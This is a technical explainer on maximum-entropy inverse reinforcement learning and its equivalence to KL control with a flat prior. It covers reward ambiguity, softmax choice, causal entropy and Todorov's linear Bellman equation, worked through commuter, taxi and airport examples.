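# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as KL control with a flat prior

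## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of what a person or agent did, a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as "inverse optimal control". Economists study a close relative called dynamic discrete choice, usually to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 and extended it in 2010. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the extended version as the most popular formulation in the field. Maximum-entropy IRL is mathematically the inverse of KL control, a model in which an agent collects reward but is penalised for departing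 from a default way of behaving. In maximum-entropy IRL, the default gives every option equal weight.

### A driver choosing roads

Suppose a driver goes from home to work each morning. The driver is in a *state* s, here a place on the road network, and chooses an *action* a, here a turn. The *transitions* P(s′|s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after that action. Most turns lead to one known place, but the probabilities also allow for uncertain outcomes, such as at a lift bridge that is sometimes up. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number we assume the driver is trying to accumulate. The rewards here are all negative because roads use up time, fuel and patience. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes how the driver behaves.

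Suppose a driver can take two routes to work. Driving to the bridge has a reward of −2 and driving from there to work has −3, for a total of −5. Driving to the tunnel has a reward of −4 and driving from there to work has −2, for a total of −6. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the bridge route has a total reward of −2 + 0.9 × (−3) = −4.7 and the tunnel route −5.8. A commute ends when the driver arrives, so γ = 1 is fine here.

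The forward problem is to find a good policy when the rewards are known, and the inverse problem is to infer the rewards from observed behaviour. The Google researchers inferred travellers' rewards from their trips on a known road network of about 200 million states, with road segments as states and turns as actions. The routes were the only evidence of how travellers felt about traffic, hills, safety or scenery. The learned reward raised route accuracy, the share of suggested routes that exactly match the traveller's own, by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. This tests only prediction, and a reward can predict trips well while being wrong about what travellers care about.

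### Many rewards fit the same trips

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern statement in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified "degeneracy" as a key difficulty, meaning that for any policy, a large set of rewards makes that policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, whether the driver takes the bridge every day or never reaches the destination.

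By Ng and Russell's theorem, a policy is optimal exactly when a list of linear inequalities holds, one for each state and alternative action, each requiring the alternative to be no better than the policy's action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the same agent in more environments never rules out this solution, because every behavior is optimal under a constant reward. More environments do help show how much better one option is than another. If a driver always takes the bridge, we learn only that the bridge is at least as good as the tunnel. Watching the driver on a few mornings with a higher bridge toll would narrow down the difference.

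*Reward shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give every state a number Φ(s), its "potential", and replace the reward by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the states that the action may lead to. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this change preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from positive linear rescaling, no other kind of change is safe without further assumptions about the environment. The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trip. Whatever the driver loses on entering a state comes back on leaving it.

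In the commute, let the bridge have a potential of −10 and every other place 0:

| Stretch of road | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −2 | −12 |
| Bridge to work | −3 | +7 |
| Home to tunnel | −4 | −4 |
| Tunnel to work | −2 | −2 |

The totals are −5 and −6 in both columns, so both fit the same trips equally well. But anyone who read the shaped column literally would conclude that the driver strongly dislikes the approach to the bridge and enjoys the road beyond it.

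While the roads stay as they are, this does no harm to prediction. Suppose a diversion now sends cars that turn for the tunnel to the bridge instead. With the original rewards, the tunnel turn is worth −4 − 3 = −7 against −5 for the bridge turn, so the driver keeps turning for the bridge. With the shaped rewards, the tunnel turn is worth −4 + 7 = +3, still against −5, so the model predicts that the driver will switch. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show more generally that the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but there is no guarantee that the reward carries over to a new one.

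Economists usually choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Better data can also narrow the choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness, observing behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

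### Noisy choices and the softmax rule

Real drivers vary their routes. Suppose a driver's record shows 73 trips by the bridge and 27 by the tunnel. A model of a perfectly rational driver puts probability 1 on the better route and 0 on the other, so any reward that favours one route makes even a single trip by the other impossible. The only rewards consistent with the record are those under which the two routes tie exactly. These imply that the driver has no preference, which seems implausible when the driver took the bridge far more often.

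The usual repair is the *softmax* rule, which makes better options more likely without making worse ones impossible. For a single choice,

π(a) = exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the options b and λ is a positive number, the temperature. With rewards of −5 and −6 and λ = 1, the bridge is e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the tunnel, so the probabilities are 2.72/3.72 ≈ 73% and 27%. Only the difference of 1 matters. Rewards of −105 and −106 would give the same split.

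When an action has later consequences, its total value from that point on replaces r(a). The literature has two versions of this total. In what Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann rationality, the driver's value for a turn assumes perfect choices at every later junction, while in the maximum-entropy version it assumes the driver will be just as noisy later on. The two versions agree in the commute, where no choice remains after the first turn, but can differ on a larger network.

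The randomness in the driver's choices can be interpreted in two ways. In econometrics, the driver always takes the best route, but each route's reward has a part that varies from day to day and that the analyst cannot see, for example because the driver heard a radio report of a queue. If those hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard model for the largest of many random values), the choices follow the softmax rule. Machine-learning researchers usually suppose instead that the agent randomises because its objective includes a bonus for doing so. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two interpretations, suitably scaled, give the same policy, so they cannot be told apart from a record of states and actions.

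The softmax rule eliminates the all-zero reward. A driver with equal rewards on both roads would split the trips evenly, and 73 against 27 is unlikely to come from an even split. Shaping still has no effect on the policy, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the softmax probabilities depend only on differences between those values. With the transitions and the discount fixed, two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang sets out this result, which goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

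Rawat and Rust give a member of this family in which, at λ = 1, the reward of each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, r(s, a) = log π(a|s). For the commuter's first turn, the reward is log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for the bridge and log 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for the tunnel, a difference of about 1, and it is zero for the rest of either route. A reward built this way fits any behaviour perfectly, because it only restates the observed probabilities as logarithms. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an analyst has found out what the driver wants.

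### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a).

For two routes, the entropy of a driver's choice is highest at an even split, where it equals log 2 ≈ 0.693. It is 0.582 at a 73/27 split and 0 for a driver who always takes the same route.

Entropy gives another way to derive the softmax rule. Suppose the driver maximizes average reward plus λ times entropy, with λ = 1. Always taking the bridge scores −5 + 0 = −5. An even split scores −5.5 + 0.693 ≈ −4.81. The 73/27 split scores −5.27 + 0.58 ≈ −4.69, and no other split does better.

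*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution π departs from another distribution p, as the average log-ratio between them:

KL(π‖p) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The divergence of the commuter's 73/27 split from an even split is 0.73 log(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 log(0.27/0.5) ≈ 0.111, which is exactly log 2 minus the commuter's entropy of 0.582. With n options, the divergence from an even split is log n minus the entropy, so maximising entropy is the same as minimising divergence from an even split. The divergence of 73/27 from a default of taking the tunnel nine days in ten is about 1.13, ten times as large. Divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, since the divergence of an even split from 73/27 is 0.120 rather than 0.111.

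The *temperature* λ sets how heavily departures from the default are penalised. With a reward difference of 1, the driver's choices split 88% to 12% at λ = 0.5, 73% to 27% at λ = 1, and 62% to 38% at λ = 2. As λ falls towards 0 the driver becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows the split approaches 50/50. Only r/λ enters the rule, so a reward difference of 1 at λ = 1 gives the same trip probabilities as a difference of 2 at λ = 2. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a strong preference followed noisily from a weak one followed consistently. Conventions differ between papers. Skalse and Abate, for instance, write the softmax rule for Boltzmann rationality with a multiplier β in place of 1/λ and call β the temperature, so a higher temperature in their convention means less random choices.

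The *maximum-entropy principle*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. If an analyst knows only that a driver uses the bridge on 60% of days and has two other routes, the principle gives those routes 20% each, because any other split would require an assumption that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence, which is that the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what then happens) when an adversary picks the true distribution from among those that fit the data. Ziebart and colleagues built their method on this principle.

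### Two meanings of "prior"

In KL control, the default distribution p is called the *prior*. It gives the probabilities with which the driver would choose roads if no reward favoured any of them, such as a commuter taking the tunnel nine days in ten out of habit. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses the same word for the analyst's belief about which reward functions are plausible before seeing any trips, such as the belief that most commuters probably dislike tolls. An analyst could use both priors at once. Gathering more trips by the same commuter on the same roads reduces the influence of the Bayesian prior wherever the trips discriminate between rewards, but the default stays exactly as influential as before.

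If an AI system is meant to learn human objectives from human behaviour, the reward it recovers has to match what people want, a stricter requirement than reproducing what they did. A wrong assumption about how wants lead to behaviour would become part of the objective the system pursues, including in situations where nobody has observed human choices.

The softmax rule already makes an assumption of this kind, since it predicts that a driver with no preference takes each road half the time. A driver who likes both roads equally but takes the bridge on 73 of 100 mornings out of habit has the same record as the commuter above. An analyst applying the rule would infer a reward difference of 1 where there is none. If a recovered reward depends on an assumed default, what does it mean?

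## Ziebart's maximum-entropy model

The equal-weight default is implicit in the derivation of maximum-entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they began with the problem of imitating a driver whose reward is unknown.

### From feature counts to path probabilities

Each stretch of road has *features*, such as its miles of motorway or a left turn at its end. The *feature counts* f(ζ) of a path ζ are the totals along the whole path, and the path's reward is a weighted sum of them:

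R(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

Each weight θ is the reward per unit of its feature, so inferring the reward means finding the weights.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that an imitator whose average feature counts equal the demonstrator's also earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. If two drivers average the same number of motorway miles and left turns, any weights on those features give them the same average reward. An analyst can therefore aim to match the counts without knowing the weights.

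However, many ways of driving produce the same counts. Suppose a driver can choose a route with no toll, one toll or two tolls, and pays 40 tolls over 70 trips. The driver may have taken the free route 50 times and the two-toll route 20 times, or the free route 30 times and the one-toll route 40 times. Ziebart and colleagues chose among such possibilities with Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, which here gives 40 free trips, 20 with one toll and 10 with two. The entropy of that split is 0.96, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for the other two.

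The general solution takes a few lines. Let P(ζ) be the probability of path ζ and f̃ the observed average feature counts. We want the P with the highest entropy whose average counts equal f̃ and whose probabilities sum to 1. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the counts, μ for the sum) turns this into maximising

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + μ (Σ P(ζ) − 1),

where the sums run over all paths. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

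−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0.

So log P(ζ) is the path's reward plus a constant that is the same for every path. Taking exponentials, and picking the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(ζ)).

Z is the *partition function*. It is finite if there are finitely many paths, but it can diverge if paths can loop indefinitely. The model is the softmax rule with λ = 1 applied to whole paths, so paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities. In the toll example, each toll halves a path's probability, so the weight on tolls is −log 2 ≈ −0.69.

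Without rewards, every path counts once in Z, so the default distribution over paths is flat. This default comes from preferring high entropy and does not require assuming that drivers without preferences actually spread evenly over routes.

The derivation also never assumes that the driver maximises anything. The weights θ are introduced as Lagrange multipliers for a constraint that the analyst imposed. Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as a reward, because computing the model's behaviour from θ closely resembles ordinary planning with a reward.

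### Fitting the weights

Finding θ is a matter of making the observed trips as probable as possible. The *log-likelihood*, averaged over trips, is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is the observed counts minus the counts that the model expects:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ).

In the toll example, the model with θ = 0 splits trips evenly among the routes, so the expected number of tolls is one per trip. The driver paid an average of 0.57, so the gradient is 0.57 − 1 = −0.43. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 moves θ to −0.43, then to −0.58, and eventually to −0.69, where the expected number of tolls matches the driver's average. On a road network with deterministic transitions, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so gradient ascent finds the best weights from any starting point.

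The features remove much of the ambiguity in the reward. A shaping term gives a separate number to each place on the map, which weights on tolls or road types usually cannot express. The best-fitting weights are then unique, unless some combination of the features is the same on every path. But the analyst excluded the other rewards by choosing the features. Gleave and Toyer point out that an analyst can also maximize the same likelihood with a non-linear reward, such as a neural network. This loses the maximum-entropy justification, although they report that it seems to work well in practice.

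Computing the gradient requires expected counts over all paths, but a real map has too many paths to list. Twenty junctions with two exits each already give more than a million. The algorithm avoids listing them by making a backward pass and then a forward pass.

The backward pass gives the destination Z = 1 and every other place

Z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

where s′ is the place that action a leads to. Z(s) is the partition function of all the paths from s onward. In the commute, Z(bridge) = e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and Z(tunnel) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so Z(home) = e⁻² × 0.050 + e⁻⁴ × 0.135 ≈ 0.0092. The bridge supplies 0.0067 of that, which is the familiar 73%. The logarithm of Z(s) is the *soft value* V(s). Here V(home) ≈ −4.69, exactly the score that the 73/27 split earned earlier on reward plus entropy.

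The forward pass starts one trip at home and uses these probabilities to compute the expected visits to each place, which are 0.73 for the bridge and 0.27 for the tunnel. Multiplying each place's expected visits by its features and adding the results gives the expected feature counts. For trips of unknown length, Ziebart and colleagues ran both passes for a large fixed number of steps.

### The Pittsburgh taxis

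Ziebart and his colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. They split the records wherever a cab stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. Twenty-two features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, and the model used one set of weights for all drivers. To reduce computation and limit driving in circles, they summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

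The task was to predict a trip's route from its origin and destination. One competing method was max-margin planning, which finds weights that make the observed route score higher than every alternative by a margin. It gives no probabilities and works poorly when drivers are imperfect. Another was the action-based model, the Boltzmann rule that assumes perfect choices at all later junctions. It assigns probability turn by turn, so two routes with equal rewards can get unequal probabilities. The simplest baseline picked the fastest route by expected travel time.

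| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Max-margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on every measure. In distance, it led the best action-based result by only about one percentage point. The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, then on a typical trip the model gave the route the driver actually took about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did.

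Better features improved the results more than the choice of formula did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the shared distance rose to 82.6% and the share of close matches to 61.0% after they added time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the features. The travel-time baseline was 72.5% in that test, almost the same as before, so the comparison looks fair.

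The 2008 fit also produced a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, on a scale that sets motorway driving at 65 miles per hour. Ziebart and colleagues explain that this cost helps to penalise routes consisting of many short roads. It may reflect a real dislike of such routes, but it could just as well be a correction that makes the formula fit the data, since a segment is a unit of the map and a driver who goes straight on has no reason to notice where one ends.

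### When the outcome is uncertain

On a road map, the result of each turn is known, but many other choices have uncertain results. The 2008 paper handled these with an approximation that is very inaccurate in some cases.

Suppose a taxi driver can take a fare worth 1 now or wait at the airport. Waiting gives a one-in-ten chance of a long trip worth 5 and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth 0.5 on average.

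Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by treating every random outcome as drawn in advance. Each draw fixes where every action would lead, so the world becomes deterministic and the path formula applies. The model then averages over draws. In one draw out of ten the long trip is coming, the partition function is e⁵ + e¹ ≈ 151, and the driver waits with probability 98%. In the other nine it is e⁰ + e¹ ≈ 3.7, and the driver waits with probability 27%. On average, the driver waits with probability 34%. This driver already acts as if it had slight foreknowledge, because it waits more often when the long trip is coming, and 29% of its waits end in a long trip instead of 10%.

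Summing over every draw is intractable in general. The researchers therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for all draws, which leaves

P(ζ) ≈ exp(R(ζ)) × (the product of the transition probabilities along ζ) / Z.

In the airport example, the assumption fails by a factor of about 40. The long trip gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, the empty wait 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the immediate fare e¹ ≈ 2.7. Waiting gets 15.7 of the total weight of 18.5, or 85%, even though it is worth half as much on average as the immediate fare.

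Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) identified the error themselves in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The modelled agent in effect picks its next state, with the log of that state's probability added as a penalty. Guaranteeing the long trip adds log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, which reduces its value from 5 to 2.7, still more than a certain 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, similarly explains that an agent with even a little influence over chance would remove the unlikely disasters from its risky actions, so the modelled agent takes risks that a real agent should avoid.

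The formula gives the long trip on 80% of days, but even a driver who waited every day would get it on only 10%, so no real behaviour could produce this distribution. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains that, in general, the entropy-maximising distribution over paths may not factor into the world's transition probabilities and a policy.

Using the path formula in IRL distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the real driver values the long trip at 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting it by waiting. Waiting is then worth 0.5 on average, against 1 for the alternative, so under the softmax rule the driver waits on 38% of days. An analyst who applies the path formula to that 38% solves 0.1eˣ + 0.9 = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for the trip's value x and gets x ≈ 2.0. The estimate is too low because the analyst attributes some of the driver's reluctance to wait to the trip's value,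 when it is due to the long odds. If the odds improve to one in two, the real driver waits 82% of the time, but the analyst predicts 61%.

### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

When the environment is random, the path formula maximises the wrong entropy. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of whole paths into two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Waiting at the airport adds about 0.33 of entropy from the environment. Even if we hold the odds at their real values, rewarding the total entropy would make the driver wait 46% of the time. *Causal entropy* leaves out the environment's part, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

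It also leaves out hindsight. Anyone who knows how the day turned out knows whether the driver waited, so given the full record of states the choice has no entropy at all. At the moment of choosing it had 0.66. Causal entropy therefore measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S₁, …, S_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}).

The 2010 model maximises this quantity subject to the same matching of feature counts, with the transition probabilities fixed at their real values. The solution is a recursion. With λ = 1 and a discount γ, it reads

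Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and behaving noisily from then on. These equations are called the *soft Bellman equations*. They have the same form as Richard Bellman's equations for perfect planning, except that Bellman's V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft equations replace this maximum with the log of summed exponentials, a softened maximum that is slightly larger.

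The change from 2008 is in how the model combines possible next states. With γ = 1, the old recursion amounts to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) exp V(s′),

so it averages the exponentials and takes the log afterwards. For the wait at the airport this comes to log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 2.76. The 2010 version averages the values themselves and gets 0.5. Since exponentials exaggerate large values, the old figure can never be lower than the new one. The agent of 2008 is always an optimist, and the more a single good outcome stands out, the greater the optimism.

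| Model | Share of days the driver waits | Share of waits that pay off |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, averaging over draws | 34% | 29% |
| 2008, simplified path formula | 85% | 94% |
| 2010, causal entropy | 38% | 10% |

Only the causal model keeps the true probability of one in ten. An analyst who applies it to the driver's 38% solves 0.1x = 0.5 and recovers the true prize of 5.

When each action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average and the two versions coincide, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The taxi results therefore still hold, because the Pittsburgh study treated the road network as deterministic. The gradient for fitting is still observed minus expected feature counts, but the backward pass uses the new recursion.

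Ziebart and colleagues proved that the causal version keeps the maximum-entropy principle's guarantee of minimizing worst-case log loss when the states appear one at a time. They note that the other entropies lack this guarantee.

They compared the two treatments of chance in a simulated game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences for meeting or avoiding the others, and each move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The models learned from five records of 40 steps and predicted a sixth. Across six settings of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better. The simulated agents planned perfectly over horizons of random length, so the variation in their moves was not softmax noise, which would have favored the causal model. However, the test was small and artificial.

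### Exact inference

The 2008 algorithm also computes the wrong gradient for the likelihood it is meant to maximize. Its backward pass produces the optimist's policy, but its forward pass runs that policy through the real transitions. In the airport example, the algorithm computes that a long trip occurs on 85% × 10% = 8.5% of days, while the path formula it is supposed to fit gives 80%.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) noticed that the published algorithms were approximate, and Ziebart confirmed this to them in correspondence. Their paper, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also properly derives the path formula for random transitions. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, the formula gives the one closest in KL divergence to what the transitions alone would produce.

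Their exact algorithm borrows a technique from sequence models. For each step of a path it needs the total weight of all the paths that pass through that step, and this weight factors into three parts:

- a forward sum α over all the ways of arriving at state s
- the step itself, P(s′|s, a) exp(r(s, a)), with the reward discounted if necessary
- a backward sum β over all the ways of finishing from s′.

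Multiplying the three and dividing by Z gives the exact probability of the step. Simple recursions compute both sums without listing the paths. Trips of different lengths need separate backward sums, so the running time grows with the square of the length of the longest trip. To avoid this, the algorithm adds a dummy state with no reward and extends short trips with it until all have the same length. The running time then grows linearly with the length of the longest trip. On a grid world of 64 squares, this padding made learning about 100 times faster.

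Snoswell and colleagues tested the algorithm on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. It predicted routes better than both the 2008 algorithm and a rule that always chose the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest-route rule, which is hard to reconcile with its success in Pittsburgh. Transitions were deterministic in both cities, so randomness in them cannot explain the discrepancy. One difference is that the Pittsburgh researchers had limited the model to reasonably good routes.

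Chance does matter in FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares of slippery ice. The researchers measured how much value an agent would lose by acting perfectly on the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm, and 597 for a 2010 update of the 2008 algorithm that still used the path formula rather than causal entropy.

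The loss of 55 never fell to zero, however many demonstrations they added. They traced this to the demonstrators, who played perfectly but still reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When they deleted the failed attempts, the loss vanished. One would expect this from the path formula, which treats an outcome as something the agent partly chose, so that a fall through the ice counts as evidence that the agent did not much mind falling.

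Exact inference can therefore make the recovered reward worse. The real airport driver waits on 38% of days and gets the long trip on 3.8%. If the other rewards are known, the 2008 algorithm matches that 3.8% with a prize of 2.0, because its forward pass uses the real odds. The exact algorithm matches it with a prize of about 0.35, because a driver who wanted the long trip and could influence chance would have got it far more often. The causal model uses the real transitions in both passes, so an ordinary forward pass gives exact expected counts, and the same record yields a prize of 5.

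## KL control and why it is the same problem

Ziebart's derivation starts from feature counts and obtains the reward weights as multipliers on a constraint. KL control starts from an agent's rewards and default behavior, and derives what the agent will do. If the default is flat, both give the same probabilities.

### A price for leaving the default

When a boat's engine is off, wind and current carry it from one patch of water to the next with probabilities p(s′|s). Control theorists call these probabilities the *passive dynamics*, and KL control uses them as the prior. Emanuel Todorov built a class of control problems around them in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006).

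The agent in these problems does not pick from a list of actions. In each state it chooses the probabilities π(s′|s) of the next state directly. It collects a reward r(s) for the state it is in and pays for the change it makes, so that each step is worth

r(s) − λ KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)).

Control papers usually count costs, so a state with cost q has reward −q here. Letting the boat drift adds no control cost. Moves that have probability 0 under the passive dynamics stay impossible, because the divergence would be infinite, so the agent cannot jump straight to its goal. Todorov explains the control cost as a payment. Before each move, the agent promises to pay log(π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)) if the next state is s′, for every possible s′. If the amount is negative, the agent collects money instead. The KL divergence is the average payment.

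In continuous problems, the KL penalty becomes the quadratic energy penalty that engineers have long used. In 2005, Bert Kappen described a similar class of problems for systems that move smoothly under random disturbances, such as a pendulum in gusts of wind. The agent there can only push, which shifts the average of the next position without otherwise changing its distribution. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) shows that over a short time h, a push of size u against noise of size σ has a KL divergence of hu²/2σ². The correspondence requires the pushes and the noise to act in the same directions. It also ties the penalty to the noise, so a push of a given size is penalized less where the system already moves a lot by chance.

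To see the trade-off in a single step, suppose three outcomes have costs 1, 0 and 0, the passive dynamics give each a probability of 1/3, and λ = 1.

| Behaviour | Probabilities | Average cost | KL price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rule out the bad outcome | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Best choice | 16%, 42%, 42% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

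Ruling out the bad outcome is worse than keeping the default probabilities, and the best choice makes it about half as likely as it is by default. The maximum-entropy formula gives the same answer. The exponentiated rewards are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum of 2.37 gives 16%, 42% and 42%. KL control also multiplies each exponentiated reward by its default probability, but here that is always 1/3, so it cancels. If the default probabilities were 60%, 20% and 20%, they would not cancel, and the agent would end up with the bad outcome 36% of the time, more often than with either of the good ones.

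Todorov's example is a fair coin that costs 1 if it lands heads. The best bias lowers the probability of heads to 27%, the same split as the commuter's 73 and 27.

### The linear Bellman equation

In a longer problem, the agent also cares about where each move leaves it. Its value V(s) is the reward here plus the best it can do from here on:

V(s) = r(s) + max_π Σ π(s′|s) [V(s′) − λ log(π(s′|s)/p(s′|s))],

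where the sum runs over next states s′. Define the *desirability* of a state as z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ). The bracket is then −λ log(π/(pz)), which would make the whole sum a KL divergence if the products p(s′|s)z(s′) added up to 1. They add up to some other number, G(s) = Σ p(s′|s) z(s′). Dividing by it, as *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* does in this reward notation, turns the quantity to maximise into

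λ log G(s) − λ KL(π ‖ pz/G).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at best zero, when the two distributions are equal. So the best choice is

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s),

and the value is V(s) = r(s) + λ log G(s), or after taking exponentials

z(s) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This is the *linear Bellman equation*. The usual Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, so planners have to solve it by repeated improvement. This one has no maximum, and the unknowns z(s) are multiplied only by constants. KL control therefore requires solving only one set of linear equations, while policy iteration, a standard method, solves one set for every policy it tries.

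Todorov tried this on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 connections. Giving every router except the destination a cost of 40 made the KL cost negligible by comparison, so the values divided by 40 approximated the number of hops to the destination. Rounded down, they were exactly right for every router, and the computation ran about five times faster than dynamic programming. With a discount γ, however, the equation is no longer linear, because it contains z(s′) raised to the power γ.

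The KL penalty also makes a state more valuable when several good routes lead from it. In a small shortest-path example of Todorov's, one state has two equally short routes to the goal, so the agent there can follow the passive dynamics and incur no penalty. In another state only one route is good, and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.6 to ensure it takes that route. Maximum-entropy agents also favor states with several good options, because they can spread their choices among them without losing reward.

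The probability of a whole path follows by multiplying the steps. Each step has probability p(s′|s) exp(r(s)/λ) z(s′)/z(s). Along a path, every z except the first appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels, with the reward of the final state left over from the last one. The result is

P(ζ) = p(ζ) exp(R(ζ)/λ) / z(s₀),

where p(ζ) is the probability of the path under the passive dynamics and s₀ is the starting state. It follows that z(s₀) is the average of exp(R(ζ)/λ) over uncontrolled paths, so an analyst can estimate it by letting the system run and averaging. Researchers in Kappen's tradition call this path-integral control. According to *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, an agent that optimises move by move and one that picks a distribution over whole paths in one go, trading expected cost against divergence from the free dynamics,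 reach the same solution.

### The equivalence for whole paths

Ziebart's formula, P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/Z, matches the path formula of KL control at λ = 1 if p(ζ) is the same for every path, because the common factor cancels. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, concluded that maximum-entropy IRL is the inverse of KL control with uniform passive dynamics. Ziebart's backward pass is the linear Bellman equation with each p(s′|s) replaced by 1. Wang, Song and Zha (2018), in *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control*, derived the same result for general random processes, including models of when people post on social networks.

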